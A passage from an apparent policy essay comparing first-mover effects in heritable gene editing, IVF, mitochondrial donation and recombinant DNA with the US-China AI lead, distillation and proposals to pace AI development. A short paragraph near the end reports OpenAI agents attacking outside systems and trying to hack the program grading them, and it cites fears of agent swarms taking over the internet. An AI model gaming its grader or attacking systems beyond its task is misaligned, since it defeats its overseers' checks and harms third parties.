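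Being first mattered to He Jiankui. In its application for ethical approval, his team said it hoped to stand out in a competitive global pursuit and predicted that its work would surpass the invention of in vitro fertilisation (IVF). He told the Associated Press that he felt a responsibility to set an example as well as to be first. He also tried to shape the ethical norms for editing. In the week of the announcement, he and his colleagues published five ethical principles in *The CRISPR Journal*, including a rule that parents should use editing against serious disease and never for vanity. The journal retracted the article three months later because they had not disclosed their own clinical work.

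The news broke on 25 November 2018, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, and more than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a condemnation. Greely (2019), in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?*, urged scientific leaders to deter such experiments, provide for disclosure and show humility. The Chinese authorities at first celebrated the achievement, then turned against the scientist responsible. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It gave two colleagues lighter sentences. The court found that the team had forged ethical review documents in pursuit of fame and profit.

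Implanting an edited or cloned human embryo has been a crime in China since March 2021, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. The World Health Organization set up an expert panel within weeks of the announcement and published nonbinding recommendations in 2021. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists proposed a global moratorium in the journal *Nature*, asking each country to promise not to allow heritable editing for an initial period of perhaps five years, but no treaty resulted.

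### Did he set the norm by provoking its opposite?

The prohibitions on heritable genome editing are only partly a response to He Jiankui's 2018 experiment, because most of them are older. A European treaty, the Oviedo Convention, banned heritable changes in 1997, and the condition that stops American regulators from considering clinical trials dates from 2015. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the world's policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited heritable editing and that none explicitly allowed it.

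The experiment changed the direction of expert opinion. In 2017 the American national academies had said that clinical trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, and He Jiankui took this as encouragement. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned him but still thought it was time to plan a responsible route to the clinic. But the organisers of the next summit, in London in 2023, called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time". The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos, and Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. As of July 2026 He Jiankui was still the only researcher known to have implanted edited embryos, according to McCarthy (2026), *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*.

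So he probably delayed the practice that he wanted to normalise. Nobody can say by how long, since the science was also not ready.

The damage may have reached careful researchers in other countries too. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt (2024), in *Innovation and Interdependence*, tested this in July 2020 with a survey experiment on 1,075 Americans. Everyone read a short description of gene editing, and some then read an invented news story, modelled on the He Jiankui affair, about edited babies born in the United States, Britain or China. The American story lowered support for funding gene-editing research, support for patients' access to treatments, and belief that American scientists work safely, each by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The Chinese story also lowered all three, while the British one clearly lowered only support for funding. None of the stories increased demand for stricter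 regulation, perhaps because most people already wanted it.

The half-point effect, measured just after people read an alarming article, is small and may fade. But a real scandal gets far more coverage. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt recall Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old who died in a gene therapy trial in Pennsylvania in 1999. Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR, has said that his death made the field of gene therapy mostly disappear for at least a decade. This bears on the sixth premise, that the gain from speed exceeds the added risk, because an accident can make a leader lose its lead.

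China's tighter rules have not stopped other failures. In 2025 a young girl died in a somatic gene-editing trial at a leading Shanghai hospital. Her parents said they had paid $860,000 towards developing the treatment and nobody had warned them she might die. The hospital's ethics board judged the death "definitely related" to the treatment, but the doctors and their institutions kept the death quiet until *Science* and Retraction Watch reported it in July 2026. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* reports that authorities then fired the two lead researchers and barred them from government projects for five years.

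The trial had gone ahead under a Chinese system that lets doctors at major hospitals test some new therapies after local review, without approval from the national regulator. The speed this allows has helped the country's biotechnology industry boom, but it has also given foreigners a reason to distrust the results. In August, two American lawmakers asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to examine Chinese trial data more closely.

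### British IVF and the 14-day rule

He Jiankui probably took IVF as his model, and it is the best example of a pioneer's country shaping the norms. Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in Oldham, northern England, in July 1978. The team was Robert Edwards, a physiologist, Patrick Steptoe, a gynaecologist, and Jean Purdy, who ran the laboratory. Like He, they had moved faster than cautious opinion favoured. The Medical Research Council, Britain's main public funder of medical science, had refused to fund them in 1971, partly because it wanted tests on other primates first.

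In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to decide what the law should allow. Its 1984 report recommended a licensing authority and a ban on keeping any embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days. At about 15 days a line called the primitive streak appears, after which the embryo can no longer split into twins, so the committee treated this stage as the start of an individual. In 1985 a bill to ban embryo research altogether won a Commons vote by 238 to 66, and only procedural delays stopped it. Parliament adopted both of Warnock's recommendations in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990.

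About a dozen countries, including Canada, Spain and South Korea, later put the 14-day limit into law, and China, India and Japan adopted it as guidance.

The order of the births, however, predicts little about who regulated well or early.

| Country | First IVF birth | First law on IVF or embryo research |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | July 1978 | 1990 |
| India | October 1978 | 2021 |
| Australia | June 1980 | 1984 (state of Victoria) |
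| United States | December 1981 | No general federal law |
| France | February 1982 | 1994 |

Subhas Mukherjee, the doctor responsible for India's first IVF birth, achieved it ten weeks after Britain's. Officials disbelieved him and stopped him from presenting his work abroad, and he killed himself in 1981. An American government ethics board proposed the 14-day limit on embryo research in 1979, before the United States had an IVF baby, but the government let the board lapse the next year. Britain made the limit law and gave a regulator the power to grant or refuse licences, so other countries had a working system to copy.

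The rule was also easy to accept because it stopped no experiment that anyone could do. Until 2016, nobody had kept a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. Once laboratories reached 12 or 13 days, pressure to relax the limit grew. The main international society of stem cell researchers dropped its absolute prohibition in 2021, and Britain's own regulator proposed a limit of 28 days in 2024.

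Being first helped Britain, which had patients who wanted the treatment, a healthy child in the newspapers and a reason to hold an inquiry before most other countries did. But Britain's influence came from the twelve years of debate after the birth, and another year's lead over Australia would have added little to it. Edwards and He Jiankui both ignored cautious advice, but unlike He's patients, Edwards's had no other way to have a child of their own, and his first baby was clearly healthy.

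### Mitochondrial donation: the law came first

Mitochondria supply a cell's energy. They carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers, and faults in it can cause fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the mother's main DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children, so the change is heritable even though nobody edits a gene.

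In February 2015, after a decade of laboratory work and several public consultations, Britain's Parliament became the first to allow mitochondrial donation. The regulator still wanted more evidence and did not license a clinic, in Newcastle, until 2017. By then John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, had already used the technique to treat a Jordanian couple whose two earlier children had died of mitochondrial disease. American rules blocked him at home, so his team transferred the embryo in Mexico, and a boy was born in April 2016. A clinic in Ukraine announced a birth in January 2017, having used the technique to treat infertility.

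Neither pioneer gained much influence. The FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the procedure. The parents in his first case declined further testing of their son, so other doctors learned little from it about long-term safety. Newcastle announced in July 2025 that eight children had been born there, with follow-up for each family. Australia had legalised the technique in 2022 on similar lines to Britain. Britain, which wrote careful rules, had more influence than Zhang, although it reported its results nine years after he did.

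Some women with damaged mitochondria became too old to have children while Britain's regulator deliberated. The delay also meant that Britain could not prevent the births in Mexico and Ukraine.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s American biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The precautions included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

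The full pause therefore lasted seven months, or almost two years if counted up to June 1976, when the National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the researchers it funded. Scientists abroad broadly respected it, and no open breach is known.

The guidelines changed which American laboratory was first to get bacteria to make human insulin, but had no visible effect on which country was first. Genentech, the first large biotechnology company, opened in California in 1976, and its scientists and their partners succeeded in 1978. They built the gene chemically instead of copying it from human cells, which put their work outside the toughest rules. The guidelines slowed some competitors. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard had to take its insulin work to a British military laboratory with stricter containment, where the experiment failed.

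It helped that the feared disaster turned out to be unlikely, so the guidelines could loosen within a few years. The pause also did not restrain the Soviet government, whose scientists attended Asilomar while it was building a secret biological weapons programme that would use the new methods.

Asilomar has become the standard example for people who want AI developers to pause. The blogger ctrlalthuman, in *Human Possibilities*, thinks the conditions behind it no longer exist. In the 1970s the leading researchers were a small circle of acquaintances, their experiments had not yet led to products, and the people best placed to break the agreement were its authors. These are fair points, but the blog is wrong to add that nobody stood to make a fortune by moving first. Stanford applied for a patent on recombinant DNA in November 1974, during the pause, and it eventually earned about $255 million.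 Commercial motives were there from the start, although few of the scientists had acted on them yet. Scholars such as Benjamin Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff also object that the meeting framed the debate in a way that left the public out.

### Do researchers leave for looser rules?

A country that restricts research may lose its scientists to one that doesn't. Moving work to escape strict rules is called regulatory arbitrage, and Zhang's trip to Mexico is a clear case. In another case, South Korea tightened its rules after the cloning researcher Hwang Woo-suk, a national hero, was found to have faked his results, and some Korean scientists later moved their laboratories to the United States, China and Qatar.

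O'Brien-Udry and Pratt tried to measure how common this is. They used the authors' addresses on about 120,000 genetic engineering papers, published between 2002 and 2021, to track more than 100,000 researchers between countries. They scored the strictness of 39 countries' rules on a scale from about −2 to 3, and tested whether researchers became more likely to move towards permissive countries after 2012, when CRISPR made editing much cheaper.

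Gene researchers moved slightly toward less strict countries after 2012. Each extra point of strictness in the destination compared with the origin reduced the flow between two countries by about 0.03 researchers a year. Across all destinations, this means a strict country like Germany lost about 31 gene researchers between 2012 and 2019, or roughly four a year. The data contain some 71,000 moves between countries. Strict countries also had fewer patent applications after 2012 than their other characteristics would predict, and perhaps fewer clinical trials, though that result was borderline.

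The researchers found no similar shift among a group of scientists in an unrelated field, which makes a general move towards places like the United States a less likely explanation. One weakness is that the strictness score relies heavily on rules about embryos, while most genetic engineers work on crops, bacteria, mice or somatic treatments. The score may instead be measuring a country's general attitude to biotechnology.

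On these numbers, strict rules do not drive many scientists out of a country. But a first birth requires only one scientist to move, so small average flows are weak evidence about the rare scientist who is determined to go ahead. The unilateralist's curse describes this problem.

### Embryo editing in 2026

Heritable editing is back in the news because of American university research on embryos that nobody intends to implant and American companies that hope to implant edited embryos one day.

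The most important research is from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University. His team had tried CRISPR on embryos about ten years earlier and mostly failed, because early embryos repair a cut through both strands of DNA so badly that they can lose large parts of a chromosome or all of it. The new study, which appeared as a preprint in June 2026 and in *Nature* on 9 September, used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA and nicks only one strand. The team edited PCSK9, a gene linked to high cholesterol, and two genes that affect haemoglobin, and watched the embryos for six or seven days.

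In some experiments every cell of the embryo carried the intended change, and development looked normal. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) describes several problems. Large deletions still happened, though less often than with CRISPR. The editor made further changes as the embryos grew, leaving some as mosaics, with different DNA in different cells. Some embryos stopped developing when the team supplied high levels of the genetic instructions for making the editor. A partner institute in Prague found that delivering the editor as a finished protein avoided this, according to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026).

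Egli concluded that the method is not yet safe for clinical use, and he expected the study to discourage people from trying. But TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* reports that Tie, an entrepreneur in the field, cites the study as a sign that precise editing is within reach. The Hastings Center's *Off Target*, an essay on the news coverage, argues that releasing the work before peer review made the technology look safer and more inevitable than the evidence supports. Egli is not a neutral party either, since he has applied for a patent on heritable editing, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* points out. The centre campaigns against the practice.

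The companies are small, and two have already failed. Bootstrap Bio closed in late 2025 because it could not raise more money. Manhattan Genomics, co-founded by He Jiankui's ex-wife, Tie, broke up after its founders disagreed about where to run the business, and it returned its investors' capital. Neither had announced a scientific breakthrough, according to 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Financial Times. Tie originally called her venture the Manhattan Project, according to Progress Educational Trust's *From nuclear bombs to nuclear genomes*.

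In March 2026 Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, in New York. It tests gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos whose families carry inherited diseases. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, she said that He Jiankui has no part in it and that she is moving slowly, with independent oversight. Preventive, in San Francisco, is the best funded of these companies, with almost $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It promises not to sacrifice safety for speed.

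Congress still bars the FDA from considering the trials these companies would need before starting a pregnancy. Origin hopes to produce enough evidence to change Congress's mind. A reporter who investigated Preventive told KQED that the company has looked at working elsewhere, possibly in the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal.

### The case for hurrying and the calls for a moratorium

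*The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming*, in The New Atlantis, makes the argument closest to the one about AI. Western countries have long shaped the world's norms in bioethics. The article argues that China's progress in AI and its willingness to experiment with genetic enhancement could give a totalitarian state "at least equal say" over genetic engineering, and that the United States is running out of time to prevent this.

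The record since 2018 fits this argument poorly. China imprisoned the one scientist known to have implanted edited embryos and then made the practice a crime. The start-ups and investors pressing for clinical use are mostly American, as are the parents they hope to serve. China could reverse its policy, and its oversight of somatic trials shows that it does not always enforce its rules. But an American rush to the first legal birth from an edited embryo would be more likely to weaken the shared prohibition than to strengthen American influence over it.

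A better argument for speed is that it could help patients. Somatic gene therapies can cost $2 million or more, while supporters of embryo editing think it could cost around $5,000 per embryo. Tie calls it unethical not to pursue a technology that could help so many people if it proves safe. IVF patients can usually avoid passing on a disease by choosing an unaffected embryo, but this can fail. Three rounds of IVF gave Ian Watts, a Californian engineer who carries a gene for a degenerative nerve disease, and his partner eight embryos with normal chromosomes, three of them free of the disease. Greely says that editing would help only "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction" of couples, such as those in which both partners have two copies of a harmful gene.

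In 2025 three organisations in gene and cell therapy proposed a ten-year moratorium. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) defend a pause of at least that length, arguing that there is little medical need, safety is unproven, and ethical and governance questions remain open. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, the stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler (2026) calls for a temporary moratorium because the science is moving so quickly. The industry behind the ten-year proposal has a commercial interest in a pause, since another scandal would hurt sales of somatic treatments and cheap embryo editing would compete with them. But the safety problems that Egli found would justify waiting regardless of who pointed them out.

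Acemoglu doubts that a ban is the right response. He compares editing for immunity to smallpox with vaccinating a child, and would rather make the technology a public health measure available to everyone than leave it to the rich. He also accepts that scientists understand the effects of heritable changes poorly, so he disagrees with the moratorium's supporters more about what should come after a pause than about whether clinics should start now.

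The practical objection is that a moratorium binds only those who accept it. Undark (2026) reported concerns that companies might avoid American law by offering services in countries with looser rules, and the bioethicist Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism". Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley and opposes the start-ups, says they cannot be stopped.

The norm has nonetheless made it harder for them to raise money. Chase Denecke, who founded Bootstrap Bio, said that few venture capitalists understand the technology or how it could make money, and that raising funds is harder in this field than in most. A partner at LongGame Ventures told the Financial Times that his firm won't invest in embryo editing for now because of ethical concerns. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, thinks the technology may eventually help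 some families, but fears that a company rushing ahead will make a mistake and set the whole field back.

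## How long leads in AI last and what slowing down costs

The equipment for editing an embryo is cheap enough that one determined scientist can go first, but only a few developers can afford to build a frontier AI model. Once they release their models, outsiders can run the same tests on all of them and work out how many months apart they are. These measurements help test the third premise, that the lead lasts, and help show how much of a lead a developer gives up by slowing down.

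### What the measurements show

The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that American companies have built every model at the frontier of the index since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Counting back from a new Chinese model to the American one it equals gives a shorter gap than counting forward from the current leader until a Chinese model equals it. In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.3, just above the 144.0 of a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google had released in March, which put Alibaba four months behind. But OpenAI's o3, released in April, scored 146.8, and DeepSeek's V3.2 scored only 144.6 in December, so a leading Chinese developer had still not caught up with o3 after more than seven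 months. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's margin of error for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, which covers almost all the scores between those of DeepSeek's first reasoning model, from January 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November.

Estimates of the lead for 2026 are mostly a little shorter. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 to be four to seven months behind closed frontier models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks on their own.

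Developers' claims can make the gap look only weeks long. The Chinese company Moonshot AI said its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, one of which OpenAI had launched only seven days earlier. But scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, warned against taking the benchmark results at face value. Chris McGuire said in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations that a joint assessment by the American and British governments put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

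Epoch dates each model by its public release, which probably understates the American lead. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, four months before its customers could use it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and that the delay probably used up a large part of a lead of several months. In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an analysis that adds about two months to the American lead to correct for this, because there is evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush their models out.

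American companies are much closer to one another. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's o3 took first place in April 2025, xAI's Grok 4 in July, OpenAI's GPT-5 in August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released three and a half months after GPT-5, scored within a tenth of a point of it. Some of these differences are smaller than the margin of error.

The United States has therefore stayed ahead for more than three years, which supports the third premise. But it has usually been the only country with a given ability for less than a year, and this shorter lead matters more to a government that wants to set rules for a dangerous ability, such as finding software flaws, before a rival has it.

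### How followers stay close

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asked how companies that spend so much less could keep up. They might invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the outputs of the leaders' models.

Ho doubts that invention explains much. Testing new methods takes computing power, so richer companies can test more of them. Google produced the transformer, and OpenAI produced the first reasoning models. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

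Copying a method is quicker than finding it, because the leader has already shown that it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a company that knew the full method on release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own model. Leaders copy too, and Arbel and Tokson mention that Meta reportedly set up war rooms to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques.

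Training on the leader's models is called distillation, and many developers also use it legitimately. CNAS (2026) notes that Black Forest Labs distilled its own premium image generator into smaller versions, and that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation for its open model Olmo 3. The dispute is about companies that do it against the leader's terms of service. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax made about 13 million of these exchanges, mainly to improve its models' coding, and a later campaign by Alibaba reached 151 million.

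Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), far more than the roughly 4 billion needed to distil DeepSeek-R1. The results depend heavily on the size of the student model. R1 itself scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition test. A model of nearly the same size, trained on R1's outputs, scored 72.6 per cent, and the smallest student scored 28.9 per cent. Ho guesses that distillation lets a follower manage with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. He also suspects that distilled models do better on well-known benchmarks than at other work, which would make followers look closer to the leaders on public tests than they are.

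Followers also save money by waiting. Leading laboratories pay a premium for new data and for practice environments, simulated tasks that a model learns from by trial and error. Months later, sellers offer many of the same products more widely and far more cheaply. ChinaTalk therefore prefers the word "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind someone to reduce wind resistance. The word covers distillation, cheaper data, published research, stolen secrets and gossip at parties in San Francisco.

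The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that the steady gap between American and Chinese AI is evidence of copying. It thinks a lag of a few months, year after year, looks more like a cycle from distillation to release than like independent invention. Ho instead attributes the steady gap to the ratio between American and Chinese computing power, which has not changed much either. Both explanations could be true, and the trend in capabilities alone cannot show how much each contributes. Chinese research papers from 2024 to 2026 are stronger evidence of distillation. Cheung (2026) found in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that these papers describe how to extract a leading model's step-by-step reasoning, the most expensive ability to build from scratch.

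American companies have started to hide their models' reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. ChinaTalk points to a grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign proxies. It also notes that a coding model's actions, such as editing a file and running a test, stay visible to the customer. A follower can run the code and train on whatever works, without seeing the reasoning. Coding is also where Chinese models are closest to American ones.

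### What 16 times the computing power is worth

The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated from how capability has grown with computing power in the past that this advantage would produce a lead of about 13 months if nobody copied. IFP then used evidence such as experiments with DeepSeek-R1 to estimate that Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The remaining lead of about 6.5 months is close to the seven months that Epoch measures.

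A sixteenfold increase is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months if they are all worth the same. Recovering 6.5 months is then equivalent to having four times as much computing power, which fits Ho's "several-fold" guess. The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what would happen if American companies used fewer chips. Nobody knows whether copying would keep recovering half of the lead or a fixed 6.5 months, so the table shows both.

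| American advantage in computing power | Lead with no copying | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (now) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | none |

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited computing power or the use of AI to do AI research. The table supports this for a cut of half, but a cut of three-quarters would be a gamble. Even then, a follower would find it easier to catch up than to pull ahead, because once level it would have nobody left to copy and would have fewer chips than its rival. Ho similarly says that only invention gives a poorer company a chance of overtaking.

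These numbers are uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) puts the lead from ten times the computing power at one to two years, whereas IFP's ratio implies about 11 months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States has only five times as much computing power as China and expects China to be three to six months behind. It says the gap is so small partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. A lead depends on how much computing power the best single laboratory can use, which is harder to estimate than a national total.

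The advantage in chips could also shrink. The White House said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Chinese companies can smuggle more chips or rent them in other countries, and China is trying to expand its own production. Ho thinks the gap in capability is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is unsure what will happen after that. He quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, who said that the gap might be widening. In one respect, the calculation may overstate China's chances of catching up, because it leaves out the possibility that better AI speeds up AI research and so widens a lead by itself.

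### Delaying releases

Governments could instead require companies to hold new models back for safety testing while development continues. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues for this, comparing AI models with drugs, which companies can keep developing but cannot sell until they pass trials. In ChinaTalk's view, American regulation is heading this way.

Holding back new models may not help a follower catch up, because the follower learns from the models the leader releases. Suppose that copying American models moves Chinese developers ahead by about six months, and that American companies hold back every model for an extra six months. Chinese developers would then get new models to learn from about six months later, and the balance between the two countries might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay the same or even grow.

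The gap between publicly available models might narrow, however. Some copying happens before a release, because researchers change jobs and spies steal secrets. If American releases were delayed by six months and Chinese releases by only three, the models on sale would be three months closer together, even though the unreleased American models were further ahead than before. Customers would then have more reason to buy Chinese models, and officials reading the benchmarks might think the United States was losing. ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose money but argues that Chinese companies would not necessarily get that revenue.

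mtslive, in *America First*, takes the argument further and suggests that coordination among American laboratories alone could slow frontier capabilities and still preserve their lead, because open models elsewhere depend on American progress. The author admits that this is speculation. No large American delay has yet tested it. The months when Anthropic held Mythos back are the nearest thing to a trial, but other American companies went on releasing models that followers could learn from.

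Delaying a model's release also does little about the danger inside a laboratory, where researchers would go on using the model. A delay would not stop an incident like one that alarmed Amodei, in which OpenAI agents attacked outside systems and tried to hack the program grading their performance.

### Amodei's pacing essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it had begun to help build its successors. He also feared what the OpenAI agents might have done if they had been more capable. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Under his plan, companies would take enough time to make models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

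He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He noted that the second is legally difficult without government support.

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If American companies slowed by more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects that had not slowed would "pull ahead". He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, and calls for protection against model theft in addition to the measures on chips and distillation that Anthropic had already requested. The Indian Express reports that he hopes a wider lead over the next three to five years would make room for negotiation. He would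 start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later seek a shared speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Amodei's figures are hard to reconcile. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but he also thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay he wants is therefore longer than the lead he says is available for it. He expects widening that lead to take three to five years, yet the danger he describes is 6 to 12 months away. On these numbers, a slowdown by democracies alone cannot provide enough time, and an agreement with China matters much sooner than its place as his third step suggests.

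His rule may also be too strict. It assumes that each month of delay shortens the lead by a month, which is right only if Chinese developers move at the same speed whatever the Americans do. If ChinaTalk and IFP are roughly right, following closely gives Chinese developers about half of what they would lack without copying, so they would slow down too as the American frontier gave them less to learn from. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, agrees with Amodei that the lead leaves room for reasonable precautions and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei allows. Above all, he doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself.

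In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. But he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model, pretraining, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

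Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead that Amodei estimates the United States has over China. It is a much larger share of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI or Google, if Anthropic has one. Competition from other US companies therefore limits a single company's slowdown more than competition from China does, which is why Amodei wants the law to bind all of these companies.

He also proposed waiting periods. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work straight away. He wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. Under that rule, a company that produced two such models a year would spend four to six months waiting, although only the work that needed the newest model would stop. Over two years, the waiting could exceed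 the whole measured lead if China did not slow down and no other work could fill the time.

Tech Trenches fairly objects that outsiders cannot verify the six-week delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the documents for its stock market listing in October, and it kept releasing new models throughout the autumn. The writer accepts that the company delayed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But rivals have little reason to match a delay they cannot verify. The evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit could in principle check the dates.

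### The reply that any slowdown forfeits the lead

Officials in Washington have mostly rejected this reasoning. Trump treated Amodei's call for a slowdown as a conspiracy, according to the ChinaTalk podcast *ModelTalk*. Senator Ted Cruz had already argued in May 2025 that America should "outrace" China in innovation and not burden developers with European-style rules.

The best case against slowing down rests on uncertainty. The lead is short and only roughly measured, and if the American government slowed down by mistake, it could not easily recover the lost months. A rival might also be closer than the benchmarks show if it hides its progress, as the Soviet Union hid its missiles. But a delay of six weeks would not erase a lead of seven months. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the safety rules then under discussion would cost perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, which is trivial next to a tenfold advantage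 in computing power. The case for keeping the lead therefore does not rule out every safety test.

The administration has also been more flexible than Trump's reaction suggests. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced during a state visit in September. He also notes that a White House accord recommended evaluators inside companies. IFP has urged the government to go further by using its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to check compliance.

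In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any oversight could. This belief assumes that leads last, that rules slow companies down and that racing without rules makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.

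That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A gap in test scores can shrink because the leading models are nearing the maximum score, and it does not measure how long the follower needs to catch up. Epoch's average lag of seven months and the American laboratories' unbroken lead show that the gap did not close. His second claim, that good rules often help innovation, relies on environmental standards, which he credits with creating Tesla and BYD. Subsidies and cheaper batteries deserve much of that credit. His claim that a rival soon gets whatever dangerous ability the leader develops is stronger. If that takes half a year, the leader has only a short advantage before both countries have the ability.

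Abiri thinks the lead is too short to justify a sacrifice, while ChinaTalk thinks it would survive some caution. Both agree that it gives no reason to skip safety measures. The argument of officials who want speed works only if the lead is valuable and lasting, yet so fragile that a few weeks of testing would destroy it.

### Whether China is running the same race

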